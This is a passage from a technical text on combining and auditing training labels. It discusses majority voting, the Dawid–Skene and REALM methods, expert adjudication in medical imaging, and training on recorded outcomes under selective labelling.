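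A more serious problem with item 7 is that A and B may agree on everything because they had the same poor training and make the same mistakes, rather than because they are both accurate. The formula multiplies their votes as if their errors were independent, so it always counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. If they are both wrong on item 7, the algorithm has overturned a correct majority.

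### When a plain majority vote is already optimal

Sometimes this extra work cannot improve on the majority vote. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with an ideal rule that uses the annotators' true error rates and the true share of each class to pick the most probable label for each item. No other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors on average than this ideal rule.

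Suppose an odd number of annotators each give the wrong answer to a yes/no question with probability $\varrho$, which is below one half. If $\nu$ is the share of items whose true answer is yes, majority voting matches the ideal rule on every item exactly when

$$\varrho < \nu < 1 - \varrho$$

For example, suppose annotators are wrong 20% of the time and only 10% of items are truly "yes". If two out of three annotators say "yes", one "yes" cancels the "no", and the other multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, a probability of only 31%, so the ideal answer is "no". If annotators were wrong only 5% of the time, the same votes would give "yes" a probability of 68%, and the ideal answer would match the majority's.

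This example needs a higher threshold for the rare answer, whereas the expensive artworks in the previous section needed a lower one. The art professionals had already allowed for rarity in their guesses, but these annotators have not, since they make mistakes equally often on both kinds of item.

Majority voting can handle much more class imbalance when there are many options and errors are spread evenly among them. With 20% errors, one class can be up to four times as common as the other when there are two options, and up to 36 times as common when there are ten, because wrong votes are rarely for the same label.

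On a balanced real dataset of 500 items with 20 labels each, majority voting and an estimate of the ideal rule chose the same label for every item, so both were right on 94.2%. On another dataset, where 78% of items were in one class and annotators were only slightly better than chance, majority voting scored 74.0% and the estimated ideal rule 78.4%.

For the real data, Purificato and colleagues gave all annotators the same average error rates, so their ideal rule couldn't exploit differences between people. On 8,715 items from the D-Product dataset, the rule and majority voting both scored 90.5%, while the Dawid–Skene algorithm scored 94.0%. But Dawid–Skene scored close to chance on two other datasets, including one where majority voting scored 88.7%. A project should check the algorithm's output against some known answers before relying on it.

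### Modelling 31 eye doctors

Dawid and Skene's algorithm uses only the votes. A neural network can also use the items themselves to learn how each annotator tends to label them. Guan and colleagues tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale. The doctors agreed with each other only 55.4% of the time, and with their own earlier grade for the same photograph 70.7% of the time.

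The training set had 126,522 photographs, and most of the doctors had graded only a small fraction of them. The researchers modelled each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and treated all the others as a single 31st doctor. Three retina specialists settled the grades for the 3,547 test photographs by discussion. The researchers removed all grades by doctors who had also graded test photographs from the training data, so the network could not score well by imitating the people who set the test answers.

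The baseline network learned the average opinion of whichever doctors had graded each photograph. The alternative used one shared network with 31 outputs, one for each doctor, and trained each output only on the photographs that doctor had graded. For a new photograph, it predicted all 31 doctors' grades and averaged them.

In the final version, the researchers also learned a weight for each doctor. For each training photograph, they combined the predictions for the doctors who had *not* graded it and adjusted the weights to bring the combined prediction closer to the grades from those who had. This required no extra labels. It tended to give more weight to doctors whose mistakes differed from everyone else's, because their predictions improved the average more.

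| Training method | Five-grade error on the test set |
|---|---|
| Average opinion | 23.83% |
| Average opinion, after an algorithm similar to Dawid–Skene cleaned the labels | 23.74% |
| 31 modelled doctors, averaged equally | 21.86% |
| 31 modelled doctors, one learned weight each | 20.58% |
| 31 modelled doctors, weights that vary by photograph | 20.63% |

The best version made about 14% fewer errors than the baseline. Cleaning the labels before training hardly helped, although the cleaning algorithm also estimated how reliable each doctor was.

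Guan and colleagues argue that predicting each doctor's grade gives the network more information to learn from than predicting an average. It probably also helps because each photograph's average depends on who happened to grade it. If two lenient doctors graded a severe case, its average is too low, but a network that has learned how the other 29 doctors grade can estimate the grades they would have given.

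Merging the grades into fewer categories can also make a model less accurate. Clinics often need to know only whether to refer a patient. A baseline network trained directly on that yes/no decision got 11.27% of cases wrong, compared with 9.92% for one that learned all five grades first.

### Fine-tuning language models on crowd labels

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply a simpler version of this idea to language models. They give each annotator $i$ one reliability value, $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1. For a question $Q$ with $K$ possible answers, they model the annotator's label as a mixture of the language model's own answer and a random guess:

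$$P(\text{label } y \mid Q, i) = \beta_i\, P_{\text{model}}(y \mid Q) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Training adjusts the language model and the reliability values together. Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to "attack" for a comment, and an annotator labels it "not an attack". Ordinary cross-entropy gives a penalty of 3.0. Under REALM, the penalty is 2.4 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but only 0.8 if it is 0.1, so an unreliable annotator's label does little to change the model's answer.

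The method works even when every item has only one label and a majority vote is therefore impossible. The language model learns from everyone's labels on similar items, which makes it possible to compare annotators who labeled different items and see whose labels fit the general pattern.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, a small language model, on four datasets with real crowd labels. The table shows test accuracy for the 250-million-parameter version when trained on all the labels for each item. The last column shows its accuracy after training on the reference labels instead.

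| Dataset | All labels, no names | Majority labels | Dawid–Skene labels | REALM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| WikiToxicity (toxic comments) | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| SentPolarity (film reviews) | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

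With one label per item, REALM still reached 92.4% on WikiAttack, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training.

These gains are probably larger than most projects would see, because for each dataset the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels. For WikiAttack, they kept 150 from each end of a pool of 4,048. The GoEmotions raters, by contrast, all had similar training and quality. None of the methods came close to the accuracy of a model trained on reference labels there, since knowing who gave a label helps little when everyone is about equally reliable.

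REALM also assigns each annotator a single reliability score for all items, so it can't represent someone who is excellent on one topic and poor on another. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, which may already be less affected by some annotator mistakes because they have learned more from earlier training.

### Why a shared error looks like the truth

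All these methods judge annotators by how well their labels fit a pattern that those same labels determine. Tanno and colleagues show that, as with the length estimates in the previous section, very different explanations can fit the same labels. Suppose annotators say "yes" to 80% of the items in one group and 20% of the items in another. Every item in the first group may truly be "yes" and every item in the second "no", with annotators right 80% of the time. Or annotators may always be right and both groups may be mixed. Infinitely many explanations between these two would also fit.

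Tanno and colleagues choose between them by adding a penalty that favors the lowest estimated accuracies consistent with the labels, which here gives 80%. An estimate of 20% would also fit the labels if every correct answer were reversed. They rule that out by assuming that, for each class, the average annotator gives the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

That assumption can hold for whole classes but fail for a particular kind of item. In the thousand made-up cases from the first section, annotators are right 80% of the time on 800 ordinary cases and 30% of the time on 200 deceptive ones. With a large panel, Dawid–Skene assigns the majority label to every case and scores each annotator against it. The table compares its estimates with the true values for an ordinary annotator and two unusual ones.

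| Annotator | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator | 78% | 70% |
| Expert who is right on every case | 80% | 100% |
| Annotator who always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 80% |

The perfect expert looks barely better than average, because every correct answer on a deceptive case counts as a mistake. The annotator who gets all 200 deceptive cases wrong receives a perfect score. Weighting the votes by these estimates would make the shared error harder to correct.

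The same thing happened when Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right only 10% of the time. On OpenBookQA, which has four-option science questions, a model trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. One trained on all the labels without annotators' names scored 44.9%, and REALM scored 56.6%.

REALM's success with such annotators is surprising, especially on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. There, 63% of the labels were wrong. If every answer were reversed, two out of three annotators would be 90% accurate, so the labels fit the reversed answers better than the true ones. Yet the largest model reached 76.5% accuracy with REALM, close to the 77.8% it reached with correct labels, while ordinary training lowered its accuracy to 26.3%.

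The likely explanation is that Flan-T5 already knew many of the answers, so the reliable annotator's labels fitted its initial predictions best. The result depended on learning the reliability values quickly, before the wrong labels could change the model. When the researchers slowed this learning, the mid-sized model's accuracy fell from about 66% to about 40%. A developer with no correct answers to test against would have struggled to tell which setting to trust.

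A language model's prior knowledge can share the annotators' mistakes, so a safer anchor is a set of items whose answers come from outside the pool, such as outcome labels or expert adjudication. Dawid and Skene's paper also covers this case, and the calculation is simpler because the project can count each annotator's mistakes directly. On a random sample of 100 of the thousand cases, the expert would get all 100 right and an ordinary annotator about 70. If the project set the expert's accuracy at 99%, the expert's vote would multiply the odds of that answer by 99, and five ordinary annotators who all disagreed would divide them by only about 69, so the expert's answer would be chosen on the deceptive cases.

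The sample must include items on which the annotators agree, because a shared error often produces agreement. Using the sample to weight annotators helps only if at least one of them knows the right answer. If every annotator made the sidewinder mistake, reference labels would expose it, but no set of weights could correct it. Where no single answer is right, giving some annotators less weight is a choice about whose opinions count, which reference labels cannot settle.

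## Expert adjudication compared with majority vote

Many projects get their most trusted labels from a small group of experts, and a vote is the easiest way to combine the experts' answers. Adjudication takes more work because the experts also have to discuss every item on which they disagree. The extra work is worthwhile only if discussion often changes the label and usually improves it. Researchers have measured how often labels change, but they can rarely check whether the new label is right.

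### Three retina specialists before and after discussion

The three retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues graded 1,813 test photographs for diabetic retinopathy on the five-point scale, first alone and then by adjudication. The adjudicated grade was moderate or worse for 210 of the photographs.

Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussions, graded the same photographs. The table compares everyone's independent grades with the adjudicated ones.

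| Grader | Moderate-or-worse cases found | Other photographs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One retina specialist | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| One ophthalmologist | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The specialists' majority missed 25 of the 210 cases (11.9%) and graded 22 of those as having no disease. It did worse on mild disease, calling 58 of 125 cases healthy. Discussion changed 113 grades and raised 97 of them. When only one specialist spots a tiny lesion, the other two win the vote, but in a discussion that specialist can show them the lesion.

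Many of the misses could be individual oversights. If three graders with the specialists' individual scores missed cases independently, their majority would find 86.7% of the cases, close to the actual 88.1%. The same calculation for the ophthalmologists gives 84.9%, compared with an actual 83.8%. But an error that all three specialists shared would not show up in these figures. They never discussed a photograph that all of them had graded as healthy, so if they had all missed the disease, the reference standard would also be "no disease" and the miss would not lower anyone's score.

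A retina specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade, and assigned a likely reason for each difference. The most common reason, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot. Another 20% involved artifacts, marks in the image that can resemble lesions, and the ophthalmologists had usually graded these photographs too high. In 16%, the disagreement was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, which can determine whether the disease is graded as mild or moderate.

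Artifacts are a plausible source of shared error, because dust on a camera lens leaves the same mark on many photographs.

Some grades changed because the specialists refined the rules. They found that the standard definitions left some cases unclear, such as whether a photograph showing many bleeds should be graded moderate or severe, and they agreed on more precise boundaries. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice, so a grade that changed for this reason was not necessarily wrong before.

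### Adjudicating a small part of the data

Adjudicating a whole training set is usually too expensive. Krause and colleagues trained their neural network on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, some from a screening programme's own graders and some from ophthalmologists. Specialists adjudicated a separate set of 3,737 photographs, about 0.2% of the size of the training set. The researchers used this set to choose settings such as the image resolution and to decide when to stop training, but they never trained the network directly on adjudicated grades.

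They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen photograph with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC for moderate or worse disease.

| Reference standard | Original network | Same network, higher resolution | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|
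| Specialists' majority | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated grades | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The AUC measured against the adjudicated grades rose from 0.942 to 0.986, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 5.8% to 1.4%. This gain can't be credited to the adjudicated labels alone, because the final system also had more training data, used images of 779 × 779 pixels instead of 299 × 299, had a newer architecture, and combined the predictions of ten networks. The researchers did not build a matching system tuned on majority grades, so how much the labels contributed is unknown.

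The results for mild disease are better evidence that adjudicated labels are useful. When the researchers raised the image resolution, the AUC for mild or worse disease improved from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but only slightly against the majority grades. At the lower resolution, a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less, so a sharper image should help the network find it. But if the majority of graders missed it, finding it counts as an error against their grade. A team with only majority grades could have decided that the sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

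The final system missed 6 of the 210 moderate-or-worse cases, while the specialists' majority missed 25. But it raised 123 false alarms on the other 1,603 photographs, compared with 10 for the majority. The researchers had set it to be very sensitive, which suits a screening tool.

### How many non-experts match an expert

Outside medicine, projects more often have to choose between a few experts and a large crowd. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) ran an early and influential comparison in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers for ten labels per item on five language tasks that experts had already labelled.

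In one task, the workers rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed each of six emotions, and how positive or negative they were overall. Snow and colleagues checked how well the ratings correlated with those of a group of experts. On average, the mean rating of four workers did as well as one expert. Matching one expert took two workers for anger and nine for surprise, and ten workers were not enough for fear.

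The differences follow from the arithmetic of effective votes. Suppose one worker's ratings have a correlation of $r_1$ with the experts' ratings, and any two workers' ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If all the workers' ratings are equally spread out, the average of $n$ workers has a correlation with the experts of

$$r_n = r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

For fear, the correlation was 0.418 for one worker and 0.689 for the average of ten, which implies that $\rho$ is about 0.30. By this formula, about 15 workers would match the single expert's 0.711, but averaging more workers would never raise the correlation above 0.77. For surprise, one worker's correlation was only 0.201, but $\rho$ was only about 0.07, so the workers' errors were mostly independent and averaging removed much more of them than it did for fear.

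On some tasks, the crowd was about as good as the experts. A majority of ten workers was right 94% of the time about which of two events came first, and almost 90% of the time about whether one sentence follows from another. Experts agree with each other on 91–96% of items in the second task. In 177 passages containing the word "president", the majority disagreed with the expert label only once. In that case the expert label wrongly identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers had it right. The 21,690 labels for all five tasks cost about $26 in total.

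Crowds can do much worse when a task depends on technical conventions. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) used tweets in which both experts and a crowd had labelled each word's part of speech. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label for 20.46% of the words. The researchers replaced growing shares of the expert labels with labels from crowd workers who had disagreed with the experts, and trained a language model on the altered data.

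As the share of human errors grew, the model's accuracy against the expert labels fell steadily. Random errors did much less harm. But when the test labels contained the same kind of human errors, the model's accuracy appeared to rise. A team that uses one crowd to label both its training and test data could therefore believe its model was improving while it was getting worse.

Expertise does not always help much. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts and junior researchers sorted research pitches into four levels of quality. Excluding ties, the experts' majority matched the reference label for 41.6% of pitches and the juniors' for 40.8%. The juniors had larger panels, however, and their score fell to 36.1% when the panels were of equal size. The experts agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.047).

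### When the experts' answer is also an opinion

On some tasks, the crowd and the experts may disagree without either being wrong. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied messages that AI agents wrote on behalf of users. For example, an agent emails a foundation to request a grant for a health fair and includes the organisation's bank balance, which the foundation doesn't need. The researchers recruited 599 people online to mark whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant to the task.

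The researchers also labelled 60 of the messages themselves. Kappa between their labels and the crowd's majority vote was 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. With so few messages, changing one label could move the kappa for leaks by about 0.03.

The annotators also agreed less with each other about omissions than about leaks, at least by kappa. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 78.4% of the time for leaks and 75.8% for omissions, but the kappas were 0.56 and 0.12. Most of the difference in kappa comes from chance agreement, which is 72% for omissions because the annotators marked them in only 16.5% of messages.

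The task was also harder to judge. The annotators saw two competing messages but not all the records the agent had consulted, so they noticed a missing detail mostly when the other message included it.

More careful labelling could fix that, but people might still disagree about leaks. Tamber and colleagues write that privacy norms "may be pluralistic, not just noisy". If so, the crowd and the researchers disagree partly because their values differ. Discussion could still produce a single label, but that label would reflect what one small group found acceptable.

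### Errors that adjudication misses

An adjudicated label can be wrong even when a right answer exists. In most protocols, only items that annotators labeled differently are discussed, so a mistake that every annotator made stays in the data.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) looked for such mistakes in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked the sections of each answer that contained errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then adjudicated 834 sections. The annotators had disagreed about 402 of these, and another 389 were included only because GPT-5 had flagged an error that no annotator had marked.

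The adjudicators confirmed errors in most of the 834 sections. A single annotator had found only about 20% of the errors the adjudicators labeled. If the researchers had adjudicated only the sections where annotators disagreed, they would have missed more than half of these sections. The 20% figure probably understates how well the annotators did, because some adjudicators counted problems, such as missing information and bad citations, that the original instructions largely excluded.

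The missing errors also affected GPT-5's measured accuracy as an error detector. When the reference standard included only sections on which all the annotators agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags were counted as correct. Adding the medical experts' labels raised that figure to 90%. GPT-5 had an advantage in the second test because it had chosen many of the sections for review, but the first standard would have made a useful detector seem almost always wrong.

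Agreement between a person and a model can hide errors in the same way. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the graders in a national screening programme. If the algorithm and the grader gave a photograph the same severity grade and it had not gone to adjudication, that grade became the reference, so both were scored as correct even when both were wrong.

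Discussion can also favour whoever argues best. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three people read 651 short descriptions of grants to US universities and decide whether each grant was for research. They disagreed on 152, and after discussion they overturned the majority on 53 of those, changing 46 to "research" and 7 to "not research". One reader had labelled more texts "research" than the others before the discussion, and the final labels matched that reader on 109 of the 152 disputed texts, compared with 85 and 57 for the other two.

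The reader may have been right most often or just the most persuasive. The three did not record their reasons, so the data can't show which. The choice of labels affected the estimated value of research grants, which was $13.49 billion with the adjudicated labels, $2.20 billion more than with the first reader's labels alone.

Small panels can leave the hardest decisions to one person. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a study of severe gum disease, two specialists settled five of their disagreements and referred the other seven to a third. Data-protection rules kept the third specialist from seeing the X-rays, so he or she decided those seven cases with less information than the first two had.

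### What happens when a second panel adjudicates

Repeating adjudication with different experts shows how much the result depends on which experts take part. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two panels of three radiologists read about 1,100 chest X-rays. The radiologists within each panel discussed their disagreements anonymously in writing, and the two panels never communicated.

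The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two sides. In the "Any reader" column, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three panel members reported it before discussion.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
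| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Voting increased agreement between the panels on every finding. Discussion increased it much further for fractures and fluid, barely increased it for three other findings, and slightly reduced it for nodules.

Fractures are easy to miss but usually easy to confirm once someone points them out. The panel whose discussions the researchers traced in detail almost always settled on "present" for disputed fractures. Marking a fracture as present whenever any reader reported one gave the same agreement between panels as discussion did. For fluid, the radiologists mostly disagreed about how much was enough to count, and discussion helped them settle on similar thresholds. A faint nodule on an X-ray may remain ambiguous however long they talk, and Duggan and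 colleagues suggest that such cases may need another kind of scan.

Discussion did not remove the differences between the panels. For every finding except fractures, one panel still reported between 25 and 66 more positive images than the other. On one X-ray, both panels were initially split on whether a lung had collapsed, and after discussion one agreed on "present" and the other on "absent". Someone who saw only one panel's consensus label would have had no sign that it was in doubt.

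Cecil and Freedman also found that a second adjudicator often gave a different answer. Two medical experts disagreed on 22 of the 114 sections they both adjudicated, and two fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203. These were difficult sections, so the rates would probably be lower for a random sample.

### Improving the procedure and limiting the cost

Anonymous comments should make it harder for a senior colleague to dominate. They also let people work at different times, so larger panels are easier to organise. Duggan and colleagues did not compare anonymous with named discussion, so their study doesn't show how much anonymity helps. Anonymity also can't stop a persuasive but mistaken comment from swaying people. Cecil and Freedman raise this risk in their study, where adjudicators saw the earlier reviewers' comments and sometimes changed their minds. Their medical experts recorded a judgment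 before reading the comments, which at least makes such changes visible.

A project can also use disagreements to improve its instructions. In the protocol that *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes, a senior expert settles each disputed item, and the team revises the labelling rules when the same dispute recurs. If the experts still can't agree, they take a majority vote. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) lists unclear guidelines, differences in experts' backgrounds and the quality of the data among the known causes of expert disagreement. Clearer rules would help with the first cause, but not with poor-quality images.

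Adjudication takes a lot of expert time. In the X-ray study, a panel needed up to nine readings of one image in the first two rounds, compared with three for a vote. Those two rounds resolved 88% of the disagreements.

In some projects, experts have few disagreements to discuss. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, three specialists independently gave the same classification 97.5% of the time, largely because most images showed no lesion. In *Beyond Cancer Detection*, five radiologists rated breast scans, and consensus labels did not significantly change the number of cases in each category. Individual cases could still have changed category in ways that cancelled out, so researchers should compare the labels case by case before concluding that discussion makes no difference.

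Checking a sample of the agreed labels takes less work than adjudicating everything. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked 400 labels from a dataset of product descriptions, all endorsed by a majority of a panel of language models. One expert overturned 12 of them (3.0%). A second expert, who could not see the first one's answers, overturned 1.2%. Both rates were low enough to support using the majority's labels for that dataset.

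## Training on recorded outcomes instead of judgments

Experts can label only what they know how to look for, however long they discuss an image, and a model trained on their labels learns to detect the same things. Judgmental bootstrapping has the same limit. A model trained instead on what happened to each patient can use any pattern in the image that is correlated with that outcome, including patterns no expert has noticed.

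### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade doesn't capture.

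*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a study in which Pierson and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to look for such damage. The data covered 4,172 patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each knee had a pain score from 0 to 100, based on the patient's answers about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. The researchers trained the network on X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295. Its main task was to predict the pain score. It also had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

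On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Adjusting instead for the network's prediction reduced the gap to 6.1 points, or by 43%.

| | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain explained | 10% | 16% |
| Racial gap explained | 9% | 43% |
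| Income gap explained | 16% | 32% |
| Education gap explained | 8% | 30% |

The network's predictions were as closely related to pain after the researchers adjusted for all 19 features as before, so it was not just weighing the radiologists' own signs differently. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. Its advantage therefore didn't come only from working out a patient's race from the X-ray, which would have helped because Black patients had more pain on average.

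Even so, the network left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained. Pain also depends on things an X-ray can't show, such as how someone slept the night before, though these influences could mostly cancel out across similar knees in training.

The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With diverse training sets of the same size, the network explained 4.9 times as much as the grade.

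Nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. Grote and Keeling note that the researchers assumed something within the knee causes the pain gap but gave no causal explanation. A physically demanding job, for example, might change how a knee looks and also cause pain in other ways.

Pain ratings also come from people. Berger and Baria (2022), in *Assessing Pain Research*, write that pain researchers often call these reports the gold standard, although memory, mood, culture and the setting all affect them. Patients may also exaggerate pain to qualify for treatment, or play it down in front of a doctor. If most patients with a certain kind of knee misreported their pain in the same direction, the network would learn that error as it would any other shared error. But patients feel the pain they are rating, while a radiologist can only grade the damage.

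The difference could affect treatment. If surgeons considered only knees with both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify by the radiologists' grade and 22% by the network's score. This comparison sets the network's cut-off so that both methods count the same number of knees as severely damaged overall.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

US hospitals use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these algorithms using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more.

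The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

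The reason is that hospitals and insurers spent about $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several causes, including poorer access to care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. The gap recurs across similar patients, so more data would only help a model predict it more precisely. If the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally sick, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those enrolled automatically, up from 17.7%.

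Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black. When the label was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year, 26.7% were. The chronic-condition model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

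Doctors had some say in who joined the programme, but their judgment corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. In this case, a better outcome label would have helped much more than adding doctors' judgment to a score trained on a poor label.

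### When only some people have an outcome

A court finds out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how past decisions like this determine which outcomes are recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out the same problem in child welfare, where an agency can learn whether a child needs foster care only if it investigates the case.

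Suppose 2,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain, and half have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Only an invasive test can show whether a patient has heart disease. Doctors give this test to most patients with an abnormal ECG. They give it to patients with a normal ECG only if something else, such as a blood result, worries them.

| ECG | Patients | With disease | Tested | Disease among tested | Disease among untested |
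|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 80 | 40 (50%) | 10 of 920 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 600 | 180 (30%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

An abnormal ECG quadruples the risk of disease. But a model that receives only the ECG and trains on the tested patients learns that disease is more likely after a normal ECG (50%) than after an abnormal one (30%). Every label is correct, and the model would do well on new patients whom doctors had chosen to test, but it would perform badly on everyone else.

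*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real patients. Three ECG models were trained on people at a US hospital who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The label was whether doctors then inserted a stent or performed bypass surgery within ten days, which the models predicted with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the models ranked the risk of a major cardiovascular event within 30 days worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478.

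Some of that drop could come from the change of outcome. Untested patients had no artery results, and such events can happen for reasons that have nothing to do with a missed diagnosis. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the patients and the final outcome the same and changing only the training label. The researchers trained models on patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had an invasive test, and applied them to the untested US patients:

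| Training label | AUC for cardiovascular events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Acute blockage of an artery, which often shows on an ECG | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG | 0.310 |
| All forms of the disease combined | 0.517 |

Patients whose disease doesn't show on an ECG get tested for other reasons, so their normal-looking ECGs enter the training data with a positive label. In the researchers' simulations, the reversal occurred only when testing was selective and the ECG couldn't detect some cases.

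Statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to tested people who resemble the untested. In the simulations, this failed when the weights depended only on the ECG. It worked when the weights reflected everything that had influenced the decision to test, but hospital records rarely contain all of that. Testing a random sample of patients would solve the problem more directly, though doctors may be unwilling to do so when the test is invasive.

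### Treatment, delay and rare events

Intervening in a case can change the outcome that a model is supposed to predict. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues studied a child-abuse hotline whose workers decide which calls to investigate (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). A visit from a social worker may make the child safer.

Suppose that without visits, a child would come to harm in 40 out of 100 similar families, and that visits prevent 30 of those cases. The records show harm in only 10 families, so a model trained on them would rate such families as fairly safe. If the agency stopped visiting them because of the model, the number with a harmed child would rise from 10 to 40. The labels correctly record what happened with visits, but they don't measure the risk without visits, which the agency needs to know.

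Outcomes can also be slow to arrive or rare. A radiologist can grade an X-ray today, but it may take years to learn whether a patient's knee gets worse. If an event happens to one person in a hundred, 10,000 labels contain only about 100 positive cases.

Developers who train language models to forecast news events can't simply use old questions to save time, because the model may have already learned the answers from its training text (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*).

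### One outcome is a noisy label

A single outcome, even if recorded perfectly, gives little information about how likely it was. In training, it is like one annotator's vote, so a model has to average over similar cases to learn the probability.

It can take many recorded outcomes to show which of two forecasters is better. Forecasts are often graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 60%, a forecast of 60% beats a forecast of 50% by only 0.01 on average. On any one event, it is better by 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.11 if it doesn't. The average lead would need nearly 400 independent events to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

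### Forecasters trained on prices and on results

In a prediction market, people bet on questions such as who will win an election, and the price reflects their combined opinion of how likely each result is. A developer can train a model to predict either the price, which is a judgment, or the actual outcome.

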